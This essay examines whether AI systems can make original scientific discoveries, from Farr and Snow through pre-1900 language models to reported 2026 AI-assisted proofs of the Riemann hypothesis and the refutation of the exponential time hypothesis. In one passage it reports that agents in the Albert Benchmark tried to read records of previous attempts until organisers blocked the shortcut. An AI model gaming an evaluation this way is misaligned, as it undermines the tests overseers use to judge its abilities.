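Djajadikerta fears what he calls hypernormal science, in which predictions keep improving within existing theories while researchers lose the ability to ask new kinds of question. His main example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Low districts were closer to the contaminated river, but Farr thought the cause was bad air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted where the next outbreak would be worst, but could not have arrived at the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind.

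This is true of the records, but another London doctor, John Snow, got much further without seeing a microbe. He suspected water, so he found out which company supplied the houses where people had died. The deaths were concentrated in houses with the dirtier supply. Snow knew to collect this information, which was missing from Farr's table. An AI would have failed if it could only analyse that table, but it might have succeeded if it could also propose what to record next.

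In another of Djajadikerta's examples, researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, but it used a patchwork of statistical regularities and had no representation of gravity. Good prediction doesn't guarantee that a system has found the underlying law. Yet AI Feynman, a program designed to look for short formulas, recovered all 100 equations in a test set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where earlier software had found 71. But people had chosen the variables and cleaned the data, and every equation was already known.

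He also describes a problem for "AI scientists", systems that carry out a whole research project by themselves. Such a system has to score its own ideas, and the easiest measures to compute are agreement with existing science and approval from a simulated reviewer. An idea that changed the field would score badly on both. Human reviewers have the same bias, but a program can apply that bias to thousands of ideas a day.

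### The abstraction barrier

The most general version of this worry is the abstraction barrier, which Lerchner formulated and Genewein and colleagues discuss as a hypothesis. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, current models have no mechanism for finding even concepts such as force and causality for themselves.

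The comparison is unfair to the model in one way, because no person before Newton could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. It took more than two centuries of experiments and arguments, with each generation starting from the concepts of the last. A fair test would let many copies of the model run experiments and write new texts for their successors. Genewein and colleagues accept that the human process was slow and involved a whole society. They imagine large collectives of AI systems, which would help if forming new basic concepts is merely difficult, but not if computation alone cannot do it. They think the direct remedy may be systems that learn from raw sensor data and from acting in the world.

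*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes more precisely what a new concept is. It treats the history of science as largely one of additions to vocabulary, such as the matrix in mathematics or "the economy" in social thought. A new term is worth adding when it makes many descriptions shorter. If defining it takes *c* bits and each use saves *s* bits, the savings equal the length of the definition after *c*/*s* uses, or 20 uses for a 200-bit definition that saves 10 bits each time. The paper argues that current models have a rich vocabulary but got it from their training data, and that no current system decides by itself when to extend it.

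Zahavy would say that compression fails to explain general relativity, so these two sceptical arguments rest on incompatible accounts of where concepts come from. If the account in *Beyond Fixed Representations* is right, the obstacle looks like an engineering problem, because a program can measure description length. Douglas Lenat tried something similar in the 1970s with his Automated Mathematician, which combined and varied simple ideas and kept the ones that scored as interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but Djajadikerta notes that many of its discoveries were already implicit in how Lenat had written mathematics into the program.

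### What published papers leave out

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examine what AI systems are trained on and how, rather than the nature of concepts. They accept that current systems are useful collaborators, and they exempt mathematics, where a computer can check a result in seconds. They find several obstacles in the natural sciences that they do not expect larger models to remove.

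People still choose which problems to work on. A program can generate materials with any property that its users specify, but somebody has to decide, in research on solid battery electrolytes for instance, whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is now the main obstacle. Bisht and colleagues think AI distorts this judgement by drawing scientists towards questions with plentiful data and a number to optimise. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use was also associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics overall. These are correlations, and they may arise because ambitious scientists in well-funded, data-rich fields adopt AI first.

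Published papers also omit much of what scientists know. Some of it is tacit, such as knowing that a recipe works only with an undocumented adjustment, or that a curve looks wrong. Much of the rest concerns failed experiments, because journals rarely publish negative results. Raccuglia and colleagues reported in 2016 that a model trained on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals chose conditions for new ones more successfully than experienced chemists did. The experiment supports Bisht and colleagues' point about missing data, but it also shows that a machine can learn from failure when someone provides the records. An automated laboratory would keep such records by default.

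Training models to give answers that human raters prefer is a further obstacle, because it pulls their output towards consensus. Bisht and colleagues tested for this by giving 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology to 12 leading models from four providers, and asking for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model produced ten answers per paper. They then converted the answers into vectors and compared their directions, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction.

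| | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between answers from different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effectively distinct hypotheses in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effectively distinct hypotheses in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten different models therefore adds less than one distinct hypothesis to what a single model offers. This suggests that a million copies of a model would not explore a million directions. But some similarity is unavoidable when every answer extends the same paper, and the experiment does not isolate preference training as the cause. It would help to know how much the proposals of ten human specialists would overlap if they read the same papers.

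AI agents' weak response to evidence may be a more serious problem. Bisht and colleagues report that Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. The underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better surrounding software will not fix the problem. The result also suggests that better models might, which weakens their claim that scale is not the answer.

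Bisht and colleagues also argue that a statistical model would probably have dismissed Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a crystal pattern that textbooks called impossible. Many human experts dismissed it for years too. They reply that science as a whole corrects such mistakes through criticism and replication, and that consulting more AI systems would not help much if they all make the same mistakes. Bisht and colleagues think autonomous AI scientists are worth pursuing, and propose that systems register their hypotheses publicly before testing them, so that failures become training data.

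### How far past discoveries were recombination

An optimist can accept that machines only find patterns and recombine ideas, but argue that much great science was done that way. Jogalekar cites the structure of DNA and Max Planck's radiation formula as examples that support this argument, and the work of Niels Bohr and Einstein as examples against it.

James Watson and Francis Crick did no experiments of their own on DNA. They built a model that fitted other people's findings, combining Rosalind Franklin's X-ray evidence of a helix, Erwin Chargaff's discovery that DNA's chemical units fall into two pairs whose members occur in equal amounts, and the known shapes of the molecules.

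Planck's case is even closer to what a machine might do. In 1900 physicists had two partial results about the light that a hot body gives off, one that worked at high frequencies and another that emerged from new measurements at low ones. Planck expressed both in terms of the average energy *U* of a vibrating charge and its entropy *S*. The high-frequency law made the second derivative of *S* proportional to 1/*U*, and the low-frequency data made it proportional to 1/*U*². He chose a simple expression that behaves like each of them in turn:

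d²S/dU² = −k / (U(ε + U))

Here *k* is a constant and ε has a fixed value at each frequency. When *U* is much smaller than ε, the right-hand side is close to −k/(εU), and when *U* is much larger it is close to −k/U². The first derivative of *S* is 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, so integrating once and rearranging gives

U = ε / (e^(ε/kT) − 1)

Planck's formula matched the measurements at every frequency. He had found it by joining two curves, and only afterwards looked for why it worked. His explanation divided energy into equal portions and led to quantum theory. A system that finds patterns could have produced the formula, but the new concept came from asking why the formula was true.

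Bohr's case is harder to describe this way. In 1913 he proposed that an electron can circle an atom's nucleus in certain orbits without giving off light, although accepted theory implied it should radiate energy and spiral inwards. No combination of accepted principles allowed such orbits. Yet Bohr also used Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, Planck's constant and an old formula for the colours of light from hydrogen. Einstein similarly needed a geometry that mathematicians had worked out decades earlier.

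These cases are weak evidence for either side. Historians chose them because the ideas succeeded, and almost any success looks like a combination of existing parts once someone has pointed out the parts. Recombination is also hard, because ten thousand known ideas form about 50 million pairs and 170 billion sets of three. Nearly all of these are worthless, so most of the skill is in choosing which to pursue. Even if Einstein made a leap that no recombination explains, a machine might reach the same theory by a route that no person would take, as AlphaZero did in chess.

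### Models trained only on the past

A direct test would be to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it could make that discovery. Elchanan Mossel explains in *The Refutability Gap* that ordinary demonstrations are not enough, because nobody can verify that an apparently new finding is new when outsiders cannot search the model's training data. A historical cutoff solves this in principle, because the discovery was not yet in the texts.

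Michael Hla tried this with physics in his project Machina Mirabilis. His model, GPT-1900, learned from English texts published before 1900, so it should not have known about relativity or quantum theory. Hla described the results of landmark experiments to the model and asked it to explain them. It was too small to reason at length, but a few of its answers resembled later physics. In one, it stated that light comes in definite quantities of energy, and in another, it treated gravity and acceleration as locally equivalent.

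These answers are hard to interpret. Newton had already argued that light consists of particles, and his followers' books were among the texts of the period. Hla also knew which experiments had turned out to matter, and choosing them gave the model a large hint, since physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from thousands of others. Contamination is another worry, because the model card for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". For the stricter version, Hla used a base model limited to texts from before 1900, trained it further on physics texts he had filtered for anachronisms, and planned later stages of instruction and of reinforcement learning for discovery. Reinforcement learning can also give away the answer if the person designing the rewards knows it.

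The failures are even weaker evidence. The stricter model has 3.29 billion parameters and can process 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words. Its sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905, while large current models are trained on trillions. A modern model trained on so little text would probably also fail to derive relativity from first principles, so these failures cannot show that originality is the missing ability. Researchers cannot easily build a much larger version, because text from before 1900 is limited and libraries have digitised only part of it.

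The cutoff date also changes the difficulty. The texts for GPT-1905 include Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work, so special relativity is a much smaller step from them than from the texts of 1850. Success would show that a machine can complete an idea that several people were already close to, which is a much smaller achievement than starting a field.

Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, which Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained on English texts from before 1931. Despite the article's title, the model cannot test whether a machine would discover relativity, because Einstein had published both of his theories by 1916 and many books before 1931 explain them. It could test later discoveries, such as nuclear fission. The team measures how low a probability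 the model gives to descriptions of later events, and also tests it on computer programming. They compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on recent text. If both fail a reasoning task, the cause is probably not the old texts but something the models share, such as their size. Leaks of later text into the training data remain a problem.

Other researchers have proposed tests that do not depend on a small model. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI can independently rediscover a known breakthrough. The AI could request experiments, and the people running the test would answer only if the experiment had been possible at the time of the breakthrough. This would test the AI's choice of questions as well as its answers. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms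 and gives them to ordinary models. This method can test much stronger models, but a model trained on text about the solution may recognise it despite the new wording.

Invented worlds avoid that problem because no book describes them. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs the Albert Benchmark (ARIA, 2026), in which AI agents have to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. Each model gets three attempts at each world, and its best one counts. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts when they could find them, so the organisers blocked such shortcuts. A good score would show that a system can find unfamiliar rules by experiment, though only after being told that there are rules to find.

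### Research ideas put to the test

Researchers can also judge machine originality by the ideas that current models propose. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 specialists in language technology to write or review research proposals. A language model generated other proposals on the same topics, and the reviewers scored them all without knowing which ones it had written. They rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

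A 2025 follow-up by the same three researchers showed why such ratings can mislead. They randomly assigned AI and human proposals to 43 specialists, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Some of the apparent novelty had evidently come from plans that sounded new but did not work well.

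Bisht and colleagues cite another controlled study, by Bianchi and colleagues, in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific work and quality fell under full automation. Neither this result nor Si's shows a permanent limit on AI. The AI proposals in Si's experiments came from a 2024 model, and the human ones were a few specialists' ideas for modest projects in one field. Most working scientists never produce a new concept on the scale of natural selection, so a study of 43 projects could not be expected to find one from either people or AI.

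## Solving problems people have already posed: mathematics and theory

Even people who doubt that AI can choose good questions can expect it to answer ones that people have already asked. Mathematicians and computer scientists have posed thousands of such problems, many of which have gone unsolved for decades. In 2026, AI systems began to solve some of the most famous ones.

### Why checkable problems come first

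When a computer can check answers, an AI system can generate a candidate answer, check it, learn from the result and try again. In mathematics this whole loop can run on computers, with no experiments to wait for.

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. Somebody still has to find the correct proofs among the faulty ones. A referee who wrongly approved 1% of faulty proofs would pass about ten of them for every correct one, while a checker that never approved a faulty proof would pass only correct ones. Engineers can also train the model on the checker's verdicts, which improves its chances on the next problem.

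Checking also makes longer arguments possible. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a 1,000-step proof without error only 37% of the time. If a program checks every step, the model can repair a mistake before building on it.

More attempts don't always help, because one model's attempts often fail for the same reason. If the model has no chance of finding the necessary idea, no number of attempts will be enough. People who think machines can only recombine known ideas would therefore expect the loop to do well on routine problems but stall on the great ones.

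### What a formal proof guarantees

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years of review, a panel of twelve referees said it was only 99% sure of the proof. In 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof, in which a computer program can check every step, and he finished it in 2014.

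Most mathematicians who write formal proofs now use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel tests each proof against basic logical axioms. The kernel works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Lean's users have also built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts vet. This work was slow for years. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project in which software engineers volunteered a few free hours at the weekend to prove one small goal at a time.

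AI systems now write millions of lines of Lean code, so it has become more important to know what a successful check means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the Xena project, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started, sets out four questions. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

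Only people can judge whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem, and it is easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. His version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the statement is false, but it still compiles. Lean would reject any attempted proof, so this kind of mistake tends to come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

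Something similar happened with one of the more than a thousand problems that Paul Erdős left. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved problem 124, open for over 30 years, in about six hours. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports UCLA mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers but left out an important assumption in two of them. Without that assumption, the problem follows from a known result. Lean had correctly verified the proof, but the problem it solved was much easier than the one Erdős had meant to pose.

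Long definitions make statements harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

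The kernel can also have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents are very good at finding such weaknesses. He published two reports on them in August 2026. Lean now comes with several kernels in different programming languages, since different programs are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under close human supervision.

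Even a flawless check cannot show that a theorem is interesting, and it does not explain to anyone why the theorem is true.

### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of problems with unpublished answers. Mail.ru's *ИИ от OpenAI обошел лучших математиков мира* describes a meeting in California in 2025 where 30 mathematicians tried to write problems that a chatbot based on OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, for up to $7,500 each. They found ten. Ken Ono had prepared a problem that he thought specialists would consider an open question suitable for a doctorate. The chatbot spent two minutes reading the literature, practised on a simpler case, and gave the right answer about five minutes later.

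When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these in September and then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. The mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a model makes no discovery even if it solves them all.

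Open problems are a better test of discovery, if they are really open. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems, explained that "open" there only meant that he did not know of a solution. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible*, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that their systems had solved nine Erdős problems on their own, including two open for 56 years. These systems combined language models with Lean, whose kernel checked their proofs.

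The most prominent claims of 2026 concern older or more important problems.

| Problem | Who posed it | Who claims the result | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Several Lean kernels accept the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | Alpöge, with Claude | Alpöge announced the result in July |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Both companies report Lean checks; independent review under way in late October |
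| Forced Navier–Stokes problem | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | OpenAI | Many consider it credible, but it has no formal recognition |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 | Turturean | Comes with a Lean version |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send points to other points by polynomial formulas. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) neither stretches nor shrinks areas, and another polynomial map, (*x* − *y*², *y*), reverses it. Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose stretching factor is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that on most inputs, an ordinary computer needs at most polynomially more queries to its data than a quantum computer does. A proof would therefore limit where quantum computers can give dramatic speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues describe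 Turturean's proof as a proposed one.

### OpenAI's fluid equations and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can blow up, reaching infinite speed after a finite time. In the forced version of the problem, an outside force also pushes the fluid, which gives mathematicians more freedom to construct a blow-up. Under the official rules of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problem, proving that a blow-up can occur under a smooth force would count as a solution.

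OpenAI claimed such a blow-up in September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents and reportedly spent millions of dollars, after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. One of those rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI's proof followed the route he and Alpöge had been taking with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Others accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. The company strongly denies this. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result.

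Lean could not resolve this dispute, because a formal proof does not record where its ideas came from. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's result shows that agents can complete a difficult proof using an approach that people had found, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have found the approach themselves.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard still calls that an impressive achievement. He expected most of the unchecked code to pass his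 tests, but in November nobody had checked it systematically.

Mathematicians also cannot work out a success rate from a list of successes without knowing how many problems the system tried. A fixed test such as FrontierMath avoids this problem, but its questions have known answers. The 722 manuscripts do show that the output is large, and checking it all is itself a burden.

### The exponential time hypothesis

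The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver has to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. There are 2^*n* possible settings.

Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed δ > 0 for which every method needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps on some puzzles. This is a weaker claim than the one news reports often describe, that a computer can do little better than try nearly every setting. Known methods already take only about 1.31^*n* steps, which at 100 variables is around 5 × 10^11, compared with around 10^30 for trying every setting. To refute the hypothesis, someone must find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, for instance an exponent of *n*/log₂ *n*.

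Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI published a method of this kind on 26 October, and that the method can also count how many settings work. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, because the method still takes longer than any polynomial in *n*.

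Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies' models had reached their proofs on the same day, 16 October. A team of three scientists then spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable, but no person had analysed all the material when the proofs were announced. If the two systems worked independently, the similarity of their proofs is surprising. It may be because the published literature already contained most of what the proof needed, so that any sufficiently capable model would have reached much the same proof.

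Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported at the end of October that researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain how they had thought of it.

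Even if the proofs hold, the practical gain is small so far, because the new method's hardware requirements are enormous. The effect on theory would be larger. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis, and the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look.

### How the Riemann proof works

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* and so on, extended to every complex number *s* except 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2.

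These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Let ψ(*X*) be a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to *X*, in which each power of a prime *p* counts as log *p*. Then

ψ(X) = X − Σ X^ρ/ρ − (small terms)

where ρ runs over the zeros. The count is close to *X*, and a zero with real part β adds a wave whose height grows like *X*^β. If *X* is 10^12, then *X*^β is about 6 × 10^10 for β = 0.9, but only a million for β = 1/2. The hypothesis therefore means that the primes stray very little from their average. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, only rules out real parts above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced a proof of that on 6 October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

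On 20 November Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note instead of a conventional paper. His proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that, before the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99%. The following day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

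The risk that the formal statement is wrong is unusually low here. The hypothesis takes a line or two of Lean, and its definition was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT carried out many of the other checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Claude wrote con-leche and helped to write the proof, so con-leche's approval alone would not convince everyone, but other programmers wrote nanoda.

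Alpöge says the argument descends from a method Sergei Stepanov invented in 1969 for an easier version of the hypothesis. In that version, mathematicians take a finite number system of *q* elements and count the values of *x* for which a polynomial *f*(*x*) is a square. They expect about *q*/2, and the equivalent of Riemann's hypothesis is that the count differs from *q*/2 by no more than about √*q*.

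Stepanov's idea was to construct another polynomial that is zero at each of these *N* values, and zero several times over. The polynomial (*x* − 1)²(*x* − 2)², for example, has two zeros of multiplicity 2, which together use up its degree of 4. In general, a polynomial of degree *D* with *N* zeros of multiplicity *m* must satisfy *Nm* ≤ *D*. Stepanov found one whose degree was low enough to give

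N ≤ q/2 + am + bq/m

where *a* and *b* don't depend on *q*. With *m* = 1 the last term is as large as *q* itself and the bound is useless. With *m* = √*q*, both error terms shrink to the size of √*q*. The same argument limits how often *f*(*x*) is not a square, and since the two counts add up to almost exactly *q*, neither can be much smaller than half.

This does not carry over directly to ordinary primes. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 2 at a point where both it and its derivative are zero, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. They applied these lifts in a chain, using each lift in place of one unit of multiplicity. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested making the chain √*X*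 lifts long, where *X* is the number up to which primes are counted.

Alpöge expected this length to astonish other mathematicians, since the chain gets longer without limit as *X* grows. It is also exactly the length Stepanov's proof would suggest, with *X* in place of *q*. The overall strategy was therefore more than fifty years old, as were theta lifts. The new part was seeing that a very long chain of lifts could take the place of multiplicity, and working out the details. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On present evidence, the proof looks more like a new connection.

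This judgement may change as people come to understand the argument. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation, building on a simplification by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein. The derivation starts from an average over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. A zero with real part above 1/2 would leave a detectable trace in this average, and a quadratic large sieve, another existing tool, helps keep the trace from cancelling out. But Holtz does not derive one of the bounds the argument needs, so her paper is not yet a complete proof that a person can read from beginning to end.

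How Alpöge and Claude divided the work is harder to verify than the theorem. Alpöge says he found a simpler setting where two ideas worked together and steered the project towards a similar situation for the primes, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, which had gone public the day before he announced the proof. But he also admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, which is some reason to believe his account, because few mathematicians would want to admit that.

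On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a 900-page draft of a rival proof, the product of nearly 12 years of work without AI. It is incomplete, but his former supervisor Brian Conrad considers it credible. Conrad also criticised Alpöge for publishing a proof he did not fully understand. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

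### Calculation in physics

Sky News Arabia reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, covering classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. Some of its answers differed from those of the experts, who rechecked their work and found small mistakes in some of their solutions. As with FrontierMath, the experts had already solved the problems, so the test measured skill at calculation. The model also helped with research, suggesting to Nathaniel Craig another way to handle quantities that come out infinite in a mathematical problem connected with the standard model of particle physics.

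A correct calculation settles less in physics than in mathematics, because a theory can be mathematically consistent and still describe a universe that isn't ours, as a physicist writing for Science 2.0 points out. This limitation applies to a recent preprint on quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. The Science 2.0 writer adds that the best evidence for an AI's theory would be a prediction made before anyone has the data, since the model could not have been trained on the answer.

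Physics also lacks a fast and reliable checker. In another trial, a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude to propose ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and write a paper together. The models produced a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

### Who chose the questions, and which predictions failed

Sceptics can point out that people chose every problem in the table. Each already had a precise statement, a reputation and a large literature, so the machine did not have to work out where to look. The physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick a question worth studying. Paturi likewise thinks people will keep shaping the frontier of research. Impagliazzo is less confident and expects AI to do most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain "until next year, when AI progresses further".

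Optimists can answer that these problems were not routine, since the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve them. Writing a long proof also involves answering many smaller questions that nobody posed in advance, including which intermediate results to aim for. One such question was how long to make the chain of theta lifts, and Claude reportedly answered it. Solving an old problem can also change which questions researchers ask. If the exponential time hypothesis is false, computer scientists will have to reconsider which problems are hard and why.

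It is less clear that people could not have solved these problems without AI. Masullo may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without it, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on Navier–Stokes before OpenAI began, though they used AI tools. Until mathematicians finish checking Masullo's draft, the evidence fits the view that AI brought some of these results forward by a few years about as well as the view that it produced results people could not have reached.

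Some sceptical predictions have nevertheless failed. In late 2025 it was reasonable to expect AI to mostly find forgotten papers and solve problems that experts had overlooked. Bloom said then that the solution to problem 124 was not an example of AI solving a really difficult or important open problem by itself. He was right about that result, but anyone who expected the same to be true of AI's results for years was wrong. Anthropic itself said in August 2026 that it did not expect the methods Claude was using on the Riemann hypothesis to lead to a proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

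Tao's prediction was more accurate. In December 2025, he predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. AI solved the high-profile ones within a year. By late November, the Hindustan Times reported that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September.

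The sceptical arguments about originality from Wolf, Zahavy and Lerchner mostly still hold, because they did not rule out difficult proofs. The main ideas mathematicians have so far identified in the Riemann proof, such as multiplicity, theta lifts and the large sieve, were all in the literature before Claude existed.

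## Experiments: how far data and physical time limit discovery

A program could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can check a claim about cancer or gravity in the same way, because the answer depends on how cells and matter behave, which someone has to observe. Kelly's case against thinkism rests on this difference.

### When the data do not exist

Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody knew whether it existed until physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva found it in 2012. Cleverer theorists could have done little to shorten the wait, because physicists mostly needed a machine powerful enough to make the particle and instruments good enough to detect it.

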